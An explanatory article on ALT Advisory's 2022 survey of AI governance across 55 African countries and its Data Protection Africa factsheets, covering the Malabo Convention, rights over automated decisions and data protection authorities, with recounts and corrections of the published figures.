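# ALT Advisory's surveys of AI governance and data protection law in Africa

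## ALT Advisory and its two resources

ALT Advisory is a public interest advisory and research firm in Johannesburg, South Africa. It publishes two free resources on technology law in Africa. Data Protection Africa, a website the firm opened in 2019, describes each country's data protection law, the general law on how public and private bodies may collect, use and share information about people. *AI governance in Africa*, a short survey from September 2022, covers the laws, strategies and official bodies for artificial intelligence (AI) in 55 countries.

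### The firm and its sister law firm

ALT stands for Applied Law & Technology, from the company's registered name. In its DevelopmentAid directory entry, *Applied Law & Technology (Pty) Ltd (t/a ALT Advisory)*, the firm describes itself as a collective of public interest lawyers, researchers and technologists, and says it has worked in 24 countries since 2017.

ALT Advisory provides advice, research and training, while a sister law firm, which has traded under three names, handles court work. Two public interest lawyers, Michael Power and Avani Singh, launched the firm in June 2018 as Power Singh Inc. *Welcome to Power Singh Inc* (Power Singh Inc., 2018) explains that the firm would litigate, draft opinions and make submissions to parliaments and treaty bodies, and that ALT Advisory would add commissioned research, training and technology. Singh stopped being a director in 2021, and the firm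 renamed itself Power & Associates in May 2023 (Power & Associates, 2023). It is now the South African office of a wider practice, Power Law Africa, which also has an office in Kenya.

The same directors manage ALT Advisory and the South African office. According to Power Law Africa, ALT Advisory puts up to 33% of its annual profits, along with staff, into public interest projects and litigation there, because donor money for such litigation is limited and paid advisory work can make up part of the shortfall. Power Law Africa's staff profile *Michael Power* lists him as executive chairman of ALT Advisory since 2017. Tina Power became managing director of both organisations in April 2026, according to Power Law Africa's *Tina Power appointed as our new Managing Director* (2026). The people who compile the two resources therefore work beside litigators who argue for the rights in question.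 This is relevant to readers, though most of the entries describe what a statute or policy contains, which anyone can check.

### Why the firm treats data and AI as human rights questions

On the website, ALT Advisory calls privacy a fundamental right that makes other rights possible, including free expression, dignity and freedom from discrimination. *Testing the transparency gap in AI and data protection* (Davis and Hunter, 2022) recounts a case that shows the connection. In 2021 an inquiry led by the advocate Thembeka Ngcukaitobi found evidence of racial bias in how much South African medical schemes (private health insurers) reimbursed doctors. The inquiry could not tell whether AI played a part. Two of the three schemes rented their software from an international provider and could not explain how it worked, so a doctor who suspected discrimination had no way to trace it.

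ALT Advisory acknowledges in its AI survey that the technology can do good, citing Togo's use of AI to direct social funds to its poorest cantons and Zambia's use of it to identify false information during elections. But the survey also cites reports of autonomous weapons in Libya and an alleged rollout of national facial recognition in Zimbabwe. The researchers expect government strategies to favour growth and competitiveness and give too little thought to safeguards. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights had taken a similar position in February 2021, when its resolution 473 called on states to work towards a comprehensive legal and ethical framework for AI.

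This starting point led ALT Advisory's researchers to look at what rules, plans and official bodies each country had for governing AI. The 2021 index they cite, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, instead ranks governments by how prepared they are to use AI in public services.

### Data Protection Africa, from 31 countries to 55

The first version of the website covered 31 countries. *Data Protection Africa has launched (in beta)!* credits Justin Bryant, a Stanford law student on a research internship, and Kwazi Nwana, ALT Advisory's technology and design officer, with creating it. Each country had a factsheet on its law and how to contact its regulator. The site also listed digital rights organisations under an "Activism" tab, and the launch notice urged visitors whose country had no profile to ask their elected representatives why. The firm therefore meant the site for campaigners and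 ordinary citizens as well as lawyers from the start.

In African Internet Rights' *Data Protection Africa*, Tshepiso Hadebe of ALT Advisory set out the plan for a second phase. The team would review every factsheet, add one on Togo, keep a running record of court decisions and describe trends in each sub-region. It also planned a way to send complaints to regulators directly from the site. A grant from the Strategic Advocacy Fund paid for this work, as part of a project to strengthen the network around the African Declaration on Internet Rights and Freedoms.

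The third phase had three sources of money, which ALT Advisory lists on the site:

- the Foundation Open Society Institute, together with the Information Program of the Open Society Foundations;
- Luminate, a philanthropic organisation;
- the Africa Mradi programme of the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser.

The site also drew on research for the Open Government Partnership, an international body through which governments commit to greater openness. Davis (2021) examined the partnership's African members in *Data Protection in Africa*, with support from Avani Singh and Wendy Trott.

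ALT Advisory announced in *New: Our full dataset on data protection laws is now public* that Data Protection Africa now covers all 55 countries that the African Union recognises. It also introduced a downloadable dataset and a series of charts, including one showing which countries regulate AI through their data protection laws. The 55 countries include the Sahrawi Arab Democratic Republic, which is a member of the African Union but not of the United Nations, and some countries that have no data protection law.

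### The AI survey of 2022

ALT AI, the firm's special project on fundamental rights and artificial intelligence, produced the AI governance survey. The research team, Tara Davis, Murray Hunter, Zahra Abba Omar and Wendy Trott, asked the same six questions about every country, including one on data protection law. The Collaboration on International ICT Policy for East and Southern Africa (CIPESA), a digital rights organisation, supported the work through its Africa Digital Rights Fund. That support also paid for the companion study, in which Davis and Hunter asked South African companies about their use of AI. Kalemera writes for CIPESA that ALT Advisory is to use a later grant from the fund to develop training materials on online gender-based violence for judicial officers in Kenya and South Africa.

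Davis and Trott, who had already worked together on the Open Government Partnership research, returned to the overlap between AI governance and data protection after the survey. *The regulation of artificial intelligence through data protection laws* (Davis and Trott, 2024) uses South Africa to test how well such laws deal with the risks of AI. By then Davis, a senior associate at ALT Advisory in 2022, worked at Power & Associates.

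When the survey appeared, Power Singh Inc.'s *New report maps the state of AI governance in Africa* pointed readers to a "newly launched portal" with further research by ALT Advisory. Searches up to December 2026 found no later edition of the survey and no interactive version of its table, although the portal may hold more than search engines show. The known version describes the position in June 2022 and does not track later changes. The researchers found four national AI strategies, whereas Paradigm Initiative, a digital rights organisation, put the number at about 16 in 2025.

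### Laws, authorities, policies and strategies

South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act of 2013, known as POPIA, is a typical data protection law. Among other things, it lets people ask a company what it does with information about them. Enforcement falls to a data protection authority, which in South Africa is the Information Regulator. A country can have the law without a working authority. CIPIT's *Data Governance Across Africa* (2026), a dashboard from a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, gives 44 countries with laws in April 2026 and 37 with operating authorities. (CIPIT counts 54 member states of the African Union where ALT Advisory counts 55.)

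Many of these laws include a right not to be subject to automated decision-making, in which a computer makes a decision about a person without human involvement. For example, a bank's software might refuse a loan without any employee looking at the application. POPIA aims to prevent consequential decisions from being based on automated profiling alone, and Davis and Hunter give loans as an example.

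CIPIT (2024) notes that the right has exceptions in South African, Ghanaian and Kenyan law, which all allow automated decisions that are necessary to perform a contract or that rest on legally mandated reasons. A loan is a contract, so a lender may well try to rely on the first exception. South African law also does not oblige companies to tell customers that they have used AI in this way, and customers can hardly contest a decision they do not know about. When Davis and Hunter sent requests to 14 large companies, nearly a third never replied, one major bank passed the query to its fraud department, and only half of the companies gave any substantive answer about profiling with AI.

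Governments also write documents about AI itself, and these differ in legal force. An AI law binds the people and companies it covers. The closest thing to an AI law that the survey team found was in Mauritius, which introduced licensing procedures in 2021 for investment and portfolio management services that use AI. A policy states the approach a government plans to take. It often starts as a draft, and the government can drop it. South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy at the end of April 2026. POPIA stayed in force, and the law firm Pinsent Masons describes it as the closest that South African law comes to regulating AI directly.

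A national AI strategy sets goals and plans but normally creates no enforceable duties. In the survey's table, Sierra Leone had a strategy but no data protection right concerning automated decisions, while Ghana had the right but no strategy. Someone whose loan application a computer had refused could at least argue a breach of the law in Ghana, but could point only to a government plan in Sierra Leone.

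### The Malabo Convention

African Union heads of state adopted the Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, known as the Malabo Convention, in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, on 27 June 2014. It has one chapter each on electronic commerce, personal data, and cyber security and cybercrime.

The data chapter (African Union, 2014) requires each state party to create a legal framework for data protection (Article 8) and an independent authority to enforce it (Article 11). Members of the authority may not belong to the government, own shares in technology businesses or take instructions from any other body. The state must give the authority the staff and money it needs. Under Article 12, the authority can hear complaints, audit data processing, impose fines and, in an emergency, stop the processing. Article 13 sets out the principles for handling data, such as consent, a specific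 purpose, accuracy and confidentiality. Some processing, including any that involves biometric or genetic data, needs the authority's permission in advance.

Article 14.5 deals with automated decisions. It protects a person from a decision that meets three conditions:

- the decision has legal effects for the person, or affects the person significantly and "to a substantial degree";
- it rests solely on automated processing of data;
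- the purpose of the data is to evaluate certain personal aspects of the person.

The software that refuses a loan based on a credit profile would probably meet all three conditions. If a loan officer weighed the profile and then decided, the second condition would fail. The paragraph has no exception for contracts, so as written it is stricter than the three national laws that CIPIT describes. But it shares the weakness that Davis and Hunter found in South Africa. Article 16 lists what an organisation must tell people when it collects their data, but does not include the use of automated decisions. Article 17 entitles people to information that would let them evaluate and object to the processing, but they have to ask for it.

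In the 2022 survey, ALT Advisory described the Convention as not yet in force. This was correct at the time, as 13 states had ratified it by March 2022 and it needed 15. Under Article 36, the Convention enters into force thirty days after the African Union receives the fifteenth ratification. Mauritania deposited the fifteenth on 9 May 2023, according to the status list in African Union (2024), and the Convention entered into force on 8 June 2023. Chatham House's *The AU took important action on cybersecurity at its 2024 summit* (2024) and CIPIT's *The African Union Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection* both give this date. The African Union's online index, *OAU/AU Treaties, Conventions, Protocols & Charters*, still gave no date of entry into force in June 2026, but its listing for the Convention was last updated in May 2020.

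ALT Advisory's assessment of the treaty was mixed. In a note shortly before it took effect, Data Protection Africa (2023) reported criticism that the Convention lacks important detail and has no mechanisms to support enforcement. Article 32 does provide for a monitoring mechanism, with regular reports on each state party's progress, but it attaches no penalty to poor progress. The note recommended guidelines from the African Union Commission to fill the gaps, including protection for human rights where states and companies use AI, and a model data protection law for countries to adapt. The firm had also written a longer document on implementation, the *Malabo Roadmap*.

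The same note wrongly states that all 55 member states must bring their laws into line with the Convention once it is in force. The treaty binds only state parties, the countries that have ratified or acceded to it. There were 16 of these in July 2024, after São Tomé and Príncipe joined. South Africa and Nigeria had signed without ratifying, and Kenya and Egypt had done neither. A Kenyan who wants to challenge an automated decision therefore has to rely on Kenya's own statute.

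## How the AI governance survey classifies 55 countries

Since national law decides most of what a person can enforce, ALT Advisory's researchers worked country by country. They reviewed the AI rules that African states already had, along with research on international tools, and drew up their six questions, which they call indicators:

1. Does the country have a law specifically about AI?
2. Does its data protection law give people rights over automated decision-making?
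3. Does it have a national AI strategy?
4. Does it have a draft policy, or a white or green paper (a government discussion document), that shows progress towards an AI strategy or builds on an existing one?
5. Has it set up an expert commission, taskforce or similar body to guide its adoption of AI?
6. Does its current national development plan make AI a priority?

The answers in the table are "yes", "no", "partial" and "unknown". ALT Advisory does not define "partial", but Uganda's row suggests what it means. Uganda had no strategy on AI alone, but its strategy on the "fourth industrial revolution", a term for new digital technologies in general, covered AI at length.

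The researchers used only public information, up to June 2022. They entered "yes" only when they had clear evidence that a document existed, either the document itself or verifiable news reports about it. A "no" is therefore less certain than a "yes", because it can mean that the country has no such document, that the government has not published it, or that the researchers missed it.

A "yes" can also be based on weak evidence, because ALT Advisory accepts a news report as sufficient. Tunisia has the table's only "yes" for a draft policy, but in the text ALT Advisory writes only that Tunisia "appears to be in the process of developing" one. Davis and Trott repeated the finding in 2024, citing a February 2022 news article about four ministries promoting AI. The table has no references for individual answers, so readers have to find the documents themselves.

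The six questions cover national measures only. Djibouti was rapporteur of the African Union's working group on AI, but has "no" in every column.

### Mauritius and Ethiopia

Mauritius and Morocco have the most "yes" answers, with four each. Ethiopia has one.

| Indicator | Mauritius | Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|
| AI law | Partial | No |
| Data protection rights over automated decisions | Yes | No |
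| National AI strategy | Yes | No |
| Draft AI policy | No | No |
| Expert body | Yes | Yes |
| Priority in development plan | Yes | No |

The "partial" for Mauritius refers to the licensing procedures for AI in investment services, which the Financial Services Commission set out in *The Financial Services (Robotic and Artificial Intelligence Enabled Advisory Services) Rules 2021*. The rules apply to firms that give personalised investment advice or manage portfolios through software with limited human intervention. The board of a licensed firm must ensure that the algorithms continue to work as intended, and the firm must keep details of every algorithm it uses. Independent experts approved in advance by the regulator must evaluate the algorithms at least every two years and after any material change. These duties are binding and fairly detailed, but they do not apply to a hospital or an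 employer that uses AI.

The "yes" for a strategy in Mauritius refers to a 2018 document on the use of AI in six sectors, including agriculture, health and the ocean economy. According to the entry in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) policy database, *Mauritius Artificial Intelligence AI Strategy* (2025), the strategy had no robust implementation plan, dedicated funding or clear accountability. A ten-member AI council was supposed to oversee the work but never became a full institution. In 2022 the government created the Mauritius Emerging Technologies Council, which has not concentrated on carrying out the strategy. Its tasks include advising on policy and arranging partnerships with industry, according to the OECD's *AI initiatives from Mauritius*. ALT Advisory does not name the body behind its "yes" for Mauritius, which could be either council.

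The fourth indicator, a draft policy, mostly identifies countries that are still developing a strategy, so a "no" is hardly a failing in a country that already has one. Adding up a country's answers therefore does not produce a meaningful score, and ALT Advisory does not calculate one.

Ethiopia's only "yes" probably refers to the Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute. The regulation that established it took effect on 23 April 2022, about two months before the survey closed, according to Digital Policy Alert's database entry *Council of Ministers Regulation No. 510/2022 establishing Artificial Intelligence Institute*. The institute is an autonomous federal body that answers to the prime minister. It conducts research, can formulate national AI policies, and receives government money and fees for its services. The survey gives Ethiopia and Mauritius the same "yes", although the Ethiopian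 institute is stronger on paper than either of the Mauritian councils.

Ethiopia's "no" on data protection is also hard to interpret because ALT Advisory gives the same answer for countries without a data protection law and countries whose law omits automated decisions. To cover automated decisions, a government in the first group would have to write a new statute, while one in the second could amend its existing law.

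ALT Advisory acknowledges that numbers alone cannot measure progress, and that the quality of an initiative and the reasoning behind it matter equally. It left the content of the documents to future reports. None of the six indicators covers whether a strategy has a budget, an expert body meets, or a regulator has ever enforced a rule, so the Mauritian strategy would have received the same "yes" if it had been fully funded.

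### The 2022 results and a recount

In June 2022, no African country had a dedicated AI law. Four had a national AI strategy: Egypt, Mauritius, Morocco and Sierra Leone. The table below compares the totals ALT Advisory listed under its own table with a new count of that table's 55 rows.

| Indicator | "Yes" as printed | "Yes" recounted | Partial | Unknown | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI law | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 54 |
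| Data protection rights over automated decisions | 30 | 30 | 1 | 2 | 22 |
| National AI strategy | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 50 |
| Draft AI policy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 54 |
| Expert body | 13 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| Priority in development plan | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 45 |
| Total | 54 | 55 | 7 | 2 | 266 |

The only difference is in the expert bodies, where the survey reports 13 but 14 countries have a "yes": Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Namibia, Nigeria, Rwanda, Sierra Leone, South Africa, Tunisia and Uganda. ALT Advisory's conclusion supports the higher figure, since it reports 55 confirmed initiatives and 30 + 4 + 1 + 14 + 6 = 55, whereas 13 expert bodies would give 54. (Adding the partial law in Mauritius to 54 would also produce 55, but then the other six partial answers should count as well.) Power Singh Inc. repeated the error in its summary, as did Davis and Trott, although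 their footnote lists the same 14 countries.

Two of the printed charts are also wrong. The chart on expert bodies shows 7% "yes" and 91% "no", which are the figures for national strategies. The correct shares are 25% and 75%, and the text beside the chart has "a quarter". The chart on development plans also repeats the strategy figures, with 7% "yes", 91% "no" and 2% "partial", where the table gives 11%, 82% and 7%. The table is the better source for citing the survey's numbers.

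The text on data protection has a less obvious problem. ALT Advisory writes that 55% of countries have a law with some right concerning automated decisions, 35% have no data protection law in force, and 14% have a law that does not address the subject. These groups should not overlap, but they add up to 104%. Draft laws may explain the overlap. Davis and Trott list the same 30 countries that make up the 55% and describe their laws as "draft or in-force", so a country with only a draft could count in both the 55% and the 35%. If so, some of the 30 "yes" answers referred to rights that were not yet in force. Data Protection Africa has a later count of these laws.

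The 55 initiatives belong to 35 of the 55 countries, and the matching totals are a coincidence. For 19 of those 35 countries, the only "yes" is for the right in the data protection law. The other 20 countries have no "yes", and 18 of them, including Cameroon, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, have "no" in all six columns.

### Why UNESCO counted 13 strategies

Two years earlier, between March and June 2020, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, surveyed African governments about AI. Sibal and Neupane (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Needs Assessment Survey in Africa*, reported that 13 of the 32 countries that responded had launched AI strategies. ALT Advisory found only four among 55. New strategies cannot explain the gap, because they would have raised ALT Advisory's later count.

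The two lists overlap very little. Of UNESCO's 13 countries, ALT Advisory confirmed a strategy in Egypt and Sierra Leone, marked Uganda "partial" and marked the other ten "no". The other two countries where it confirmed a strategy, Mauritius and Morocco, had not answered UNESCO.

UNESCO sent its questionnaire through its national commissions, which were to pass it to the authorities responsible for AI, but many kinds of bodies replied. Eswatini's answer came from a university department of journalism and mass communication, and São Tomé and Príncipe's came from the ministry of tourism, culture, commerce and industry. Both countries are among the 13. Sibal and Neupane warn that some respondents may not have known enough to answer every question with authority. They present the results as totals to identify shared needs, not to compare countries.

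Some of the 13 strategies were also unfinished. Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe are listed among the countries that had "launched" strategies, but all three told UNESCO that their work on AI strategy and policy was under way and not yet online. Other answers probably referred to broader documents. Congo cited Vision Congo Digital 2025 as an AI governance instrument, though its title suggests a general plan for digital development. The question about legislation was also worded more broadly than ALT Advisory's test of a dedicated AI law. Six countries reported legislation on some of the challenges of AI, including Benin, whose general digital code would not meet that test.

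ALT Advisory presents UNESCO's results as complementary to its own. It concludes that many initiatives are not yet public because governments develop them in private, are slow to finish them, or both, and it is concerned that the public has no say. This explanation is plausible for Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe, but less so for development plans, which governments usually publish. Respondents in 21 of the 32 countries told UNESCO that AI was a priority in their development plans, while ALT Advisory found this in six countries, and only Sierra Leone and Zimbabwe are on both lists. Some governments may have replaced their plans between the two surveys, but it seems more likely that many respondents interpreted "priority" broadly.

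ALT Advisory's method cannot detect a strategy that a government has adopted but not published, and it depends on the researchers finding what is public. UNESCO's method can pick up unpublished work, but it has no information on countries that did not reply and does not check the replies of those that did. ALT Advisory's count of four strategies is the better figure for what a citizen or a court could consult in 2022. It was soon out of date, since Davis and Trott listed seven strategies in their 2024 article.

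### Whether data protection law is enough

Of the 55 initiatives in the survey, 30 are provisions in data protection laws. ALT Advisory argues that these provisions are probably too weak a basis for governing AI. It cites UNESCO's view that data protection laws may need updating for AI and that people need legal protection against algorithmic bias, meaning software that treats some groups worse than others. It adds that parliaments, governments and courts need the skills to write and enforce the rules.

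ALT Advisory also states that no legal protection against algorithmic bias exists in Africa, but its evidence does not establish this. None of the six indicators covers discrimination law, and nine countries had told UNESCO that they did have such protection. Those nine answers have the same weaknesses as the answers on strategies, so it remains unclear whether any African country has such protection.

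The survey team did not analyse the content of the laws, so the survey alone cannot show that the laws are too weak. Davis and Trott examine the content of one law, South Africa's POPIA. They begin with a difficulty that AI creates for two common data protection principles, consent and a specific purpose. An AI system may find new uses for information after it is collected, and people cannot meaningfully consent to a use that does not exist yet.

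They then look at three points in the Act, including inferred information. For example, a shop's software might guess a customer's gender from past purchases. POPIA does not settle whether this guess is new personal information with its own protection, and the customer may not know that it exists. Such guesses will also sometimes be wrong, although data is supposed to be accurate under the law.

POPIA does not apply to de-identified information, from which an organisation has removed whatever could identify a person. The Act requires the organisation to delete anything that a "reasonably foreseeable method" could use to identify someone, but AI has made it much easier to identify people by combining datasets. A company might share data that it cannot trace back to anyone, but the recipient might have tools that can. The Act does not make clear which of them would be responsible, or whether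 the mere existence of such tools makes identification foreseeable.

The last is section 71, the provision on automated decisions. Davis and Trott criticise the contract exception, the lack of any duty to tell people, and its undefined terms. The section covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and it is unclear whether it still applies if a bank employee approves the software's refusal of a loan with one click. At the time of writing, the Information Regulator had issued no guidelines on the question.

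Davis and Trott conclude that data protection law in South Africa reduces the risks of AI somewhat but is insufficient, and that the same is arguably true in other African countries with comparable provisions. Their argument is convincing on the wording of the South African statute. However, they analyze only that statute, and they belong to the team that first made the argument, so their analysis is not an independent test of it.

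The surveys' examples show that a data protection law can do more than South Africa's POPIA does. In Botswana and Morocco, organisations must notify the regulator before they process personal information automatically. In Benin, they need prior approval from the data protection authority for automated processing that is likely to exclude people from a right, service or contract. They must also tell people when a decision was automated and explain its logic and likely consequences. Benin's law also provides for a public list of the automated processing in use.

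Part of the weakness comes from how South Africa drafted its Act, which parliament could amend. But even a better-drafted data protection law would not cover AI systems that process no personal information, such as software that monitors machinery in a mine, however dangerous their mistakes may be.

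## How Data Protection Africa turns a law into data

Data Protection Africa covers each country's data protection law in 43 short answers and several passages of prose, which together make up most of the country's factsheet. The questions are the same for every country, so readers can compare laws and researchers can count them. The AI survey answers only one question about each law, on automated decisions.

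### The Cabo Verde factsheet

Cabo Verde is a good example because it was the first African country to pass a comprehensive data protection law, in 2001. The law closely followed European models. Two further laws in 2013 updated it and set out the duties of the data protection authority, the National Data Protection Commission. Data Protection Africa's *Cabo Verde Data Protection Factsheet*, last updated on 25 May 2022, covers all three laws.

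| Block | Form | Content for Cabo Verde |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution and laws | Prose | History of the three laws and a list of people's rights |
| Treaties | 6 coded answers | "Acceded", "ratified", "signed" or "no" for each treaty |
| Scope and exclusions | 14 coded answers | Covers public bodies and companies; excludes only personal and domestic use |
| Definitions | Prose | Sensitive data includes health, ethnic origin and genetic information |
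| Lawful grounds | Prose | Consent, or one of five other grounds, such as a contract |
| Transparency | 10 coded answers | A public register of data processing, but no duty to report a data breach |
| Enforcement | 12 coded answers | An authority with three members and powers to investigate |
| Individual rights | 6 coded answers | Access and correction, but not deletion |
| Transfers abroad | Prose | Allowed if the other country protects data adequately, with exceptions |
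| Automated decisions | 1 coded answer | "Yes" |

Most coded answers are "yes" or "no", but there are four others. "Unclear" seems to mean that the law does not settle the point. For example, Cabo Verde's authority must write an annual report, but whether the report is public is coded "unclear". Davis explains in a longer brief on the country, for the Open Government Partnership research, that the law does not specify whether the authority must publish it. "Unknown" means that the researchers could not analyse the law. "NA" (not applicable) follows from an earlier "no", so a law with no duty to report data breaches has "NA" for the reporting deadline. "Partial" is rarer. It appears in Data Protection Africa's *Nigeria Data Protection Factsheet* as the answer for the duty to tell people about a breach of their data.

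The prose and the coded answers both cover people's rights, but they conflict for Cabo Verde. The coded answer on whether people can request deletion of their data is "no". But the prose lists a right to have data deleted if it is inaccurate, incomplete or out of date, and adds that citizens have a constitutional right to have data about them destroyed. Davis also lists a right to erasure. Data Protection Africa's *Senegal Data Protection Factsheet* has almost identical prose, but its coded answers are "yes" on deletion and "yes" on whether the person must justify the request. Cabo Verde should probably have the same two answers. Its "no" on deletion also made the answer on justification "NA".

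Translation can also affect the coding. In the official English version of the 2001 law, the sentence on public security and national defence is missing its main verb, so the law "shall to the processing" of such data. Davis thought the missing word was probably "apply", which fits the factsheet's "no" for a national security exclusion. If the missing words were "not apply", the answer would be "yes".

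Even a correct code leaves out a lot. Cabo Verde has a "yes" for automated decisions. According to Davis, the right behind that code covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects or significantly affect a person, including evaluations of work performance and creditworthiness. It does not cover decisions taken in the course of a contract or ones that the authority has approved. An organisation that violates the right faces a fine of 100,000 to 1,000,000 escudos. The factsheet does not mention the contract exception, which would matter to a loan applicant.

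Davis's briefs also give an article number for most answers. The factsheets do not, so anyone who doubts one of their coded answers has to search the law for the relevant provision.

### Is Cabo Verde's authority independent?

The factsheet records "no" for whether the authority is independently structured, but *Cabo Verde Law and Practice* (Raposo Bernardo, Andrade Correia and colleagues, 2026) describes the same commission as an independent administrative entity.

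Both can be right, because to pass Data Protection Africa's test, an authority must not exist within another public body or take instructions from one. Davis describes the commission as an independent administrative authority that "operates within the National Assembly", so it fails the first part of the test even if nobody gives it instructions. It must send the Assembly monthly reports, but it can make binding decisions, which people can challenge in court.

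The "no" is correct under the site's definition, but it does not show that the government controls the commission. Data Protection Africa's *Côte d’Ivoire Data Protection Factsheet* also gives a "no" for a different arrangement, in which the telecommunications regulator doubles as the data protection authority. A parliamentary majority might put pressure on Cabo Verde's commission, whereas in Côte d'Ivoire the risk is more that one body has to regulate phone companies both as businesses and as holders of personal data.

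Deciding whether members have "adequate" protection against undue removal takes more judgement, because the factsheet does not define "adequate". The answer is "no" for Cabo Verde and "yes" for Côte d'Ivoire.

### What users can compute from the dataset

Researchers and activists can download the dataset for their own analyses, and Data Protection Africa describes its methods on a separate page. The coded answers are the part that can be counted. Here are six of them for five countries. Mali's come from Data Protection Africa's *Mali Data Protection Factsheet*.

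| Question | Cabo Verde | Côte d'Ivoire | Mali | Nigeria | Senegal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must organisations report a data breach to the authority? | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Is the authority independently structured? | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can it raise money outside the state budget? | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Are its members protected against undue removal? | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
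| Can people request deletion? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a right concerning automated decisions? | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

A user can count the answers in one row and find, for example, that only one law here requires organisations to report breaches to the authority. A user can also combine rows to see that all three structurally independent authorities can raise their own money, but only two of them clearly have protection against undue removal.

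The prose is harder to use in this way. Côte d'Ivoire, for example, has a strong safeguard that requires an organisation to get the regulator's permission before it processes sensitive data. None of the coded questions covers this, so anyone who wanted to count the countries with such a rule would have to read every factsheet and code the answers themselves.

Users should also check the answers that matter most to their argument. Côte d'Ivoire's factsheet, for example, lists "no" for criminal penalties, but Davis found that the law provides for both criminal and administrative penalties.

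### How independent the authorities are across Africa

ALT Advisory used the coded answers for a short analysis of the continent's authorities, Data Protection Africa's *How independent are African data protection authorities?* As of June 2023, 36 of the 55 countries had a data protection law, and all 36 laws provided for an authority. The main results were:

- 16 authorities were independent in structure;
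- 24 received money from the state budget or a related legislative body;
- 22 could raise outside funding or their own revenue, and the position of another 13 was unclear;
- 11 had adequate protection against undue removal of their heads, 11 did not, and 14 were unclear.

The analysis gives the first result as about 46%, but 16 of 36 is 44%. The calculation may have left out one country, since 16 of 35 is about 46%.

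The analysis is also unclear about which 36 countries its percentages cover. It first describes them as the countries with laws, then as countries with "either a law or a draft bill". Three more countries had draft bills, which would make 39. At least two of the countries with laws, Tanzania and Equatorial Guinea, are marked "unknown" on every question about the authority. The researchers must have either counted these two as unclear or left them out.

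The 20 authorities outside the 16 include some that failed the structural test and some whose position was unclear, so they are not necessarily under political control. Some of those that failed may resemble Cabo Verde's commission, which is attached to a parliament.

The result on state funding is hard to interpret for another reason. The researchers point out that a state budget gives an authority a fairly predictable income but also gives politicians a way to interfere. A "yes" on this question is therefore neither good nor bad in itself, and it would be a mistake to count it with the other three in an independence score.

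All these answers describe what the law provides, which can be very different from what happens in practice. Nigeria has "yes" for all four questions, but Dorcas Tsebee and Ridwan Oloyede, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, report a lawsuit against the Nigerian government for not funding the authority. Madagascar's law came into force in 2015, but the country still had no authority when Data Protection Africa wrote its *Madagascar Data Protection Factsheet*. Tunisia's 2004 law created an authority, but Data Protection Africa notes that the authority neither worked independently nor punished violations until 2015. This history is in the text of the factsheet and would not show up in a count of the coded answers.

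### Why the count on automated decisions fell from 30 to 25

In its 2022 survey, ALT Advisory answered "yes" for 30 countries on whether they have data protection rights over automated decisions. A later analysis, Data Protection Africa's *Which African data protection laws regulate AI?*, found such rights in 25 of 36 laws, partial protection in three and none in eight. Comparing the two lists explains the difference.

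| Change since the 2022 survey | Countries | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| From "yes" to none | Côte d'Ivoire, Mali, Senegal, Tunisia | −4 |
| From "yes" to partial | Botswana, Madagascar, Uganda | −3 |
| Added | Probably Equatorial Guinea and Tanzania | +2 |

The analysis lists the countries with partial protection or none, but not the 25. If the other 23 countries with a "yes" in the survey are still among them, the analysis must have added two more. Equatorial Guinea and Tanzania are the most likely additions, since both had a data protection law and neither is among the 11 countries listed.

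However, the researchers had not analysed either law. The Tanzanian Act was available only in Kiswahili, according to Data Protection Africa's *Tanzania Data Protection Factsheet*, and Equatorial Guinea's law was available only in Spanish, according to its *Equatorial Guinea Data Protection Factsheet*. Both factsheets list automated decisions as "unknown". Most likely, someone subtracted the three partial laws and the eight without protection from 36, and so counted these two unread laws as a "yes".

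This turned out to be right for Tanzania. Section 36 of the English text of the *Personal Data Protection Act* covers "rights in relation to automated decision making". It is still unclear whether it is right for Equatorial Guinea's law.

The four countries that moved from "yes" to none also need checking. For Tunisia, the new answer looks correct. Its factsheet lists no right on automated decisions, and the news site African Manager reports that a reform bill would establish one, which would hardly be necessary if the law already had it. The survey's "yes" may have come from a looser test. *The Organic Act 2004 63* (2004) requires organisations to notify the authority about data processing and treats a month without a reply as acceptance, but this gives people no right to refuse an automated decision.

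Mali's new answer is also plausible. Its factsheet lists a right to obtain the reasoning used in data processing. This could help someone understand why a computer rejected their loan application, but they would still be subject to the decision.

The other two, for Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire, look like mistakes. Senegal's factsheet lists a right not to be subject to a decision with adverse legal consequences made solely by automated processing, but the coded answer at the bottom of the page is "no". Côte d'Ivoire's factsheet has the same contradiction. The wording for both is very close to Cabo Verde's, which is coded "yes", and the survey also had "yes" for both countries. The prose is probably right, because a researcher is more likely to enter a wrong code than to describe a right that the law does not contain.

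With these corrections, 26 of the 36 laws have the right, three have partial protection, six have none and one is unknown. These counts are still estimates because they rely on the factsheets for most countries. Botswana's "partial" answer also looks out of date, since the Act in Botswana Laws' *Data Protection* now has a section on automated individual decision-making, including profiling.

### How definitions and denominators change the answer

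Tsebee and Oloyede give a much higher figure in their IAPP article, where they say that 35 of 39 data protection laws recognise the right. They do not list the countries. The table below shows how the choice of denominator affects each count.

| Count | Laws with the right | Share of laws | Share of 55 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI survey, 2022 | 30 | Not given | 55% |
| Data Protection Africa, as published | 25 of 36 | 69% | 45% |
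| Data Protection Africa, including partial | 28 of 36 | 78% | 51% |
| IAPP | 35 of 39 | 90% | 64% |

Between the first two counts, the number of countries with the right fell from 30 to 25, but the headline percentage rose from 55% to 69% because the researchers divided the second figure by the number of laws instead of the number of countries. The share of countries is more useful for estimating how widely people have the right, while the share of laws is better for judging how legislators write data protection laws, because it leaves out countries that have none. CIPIT's 2026 count found 44 laws, so 36 and 39 are both now too low as denominators.

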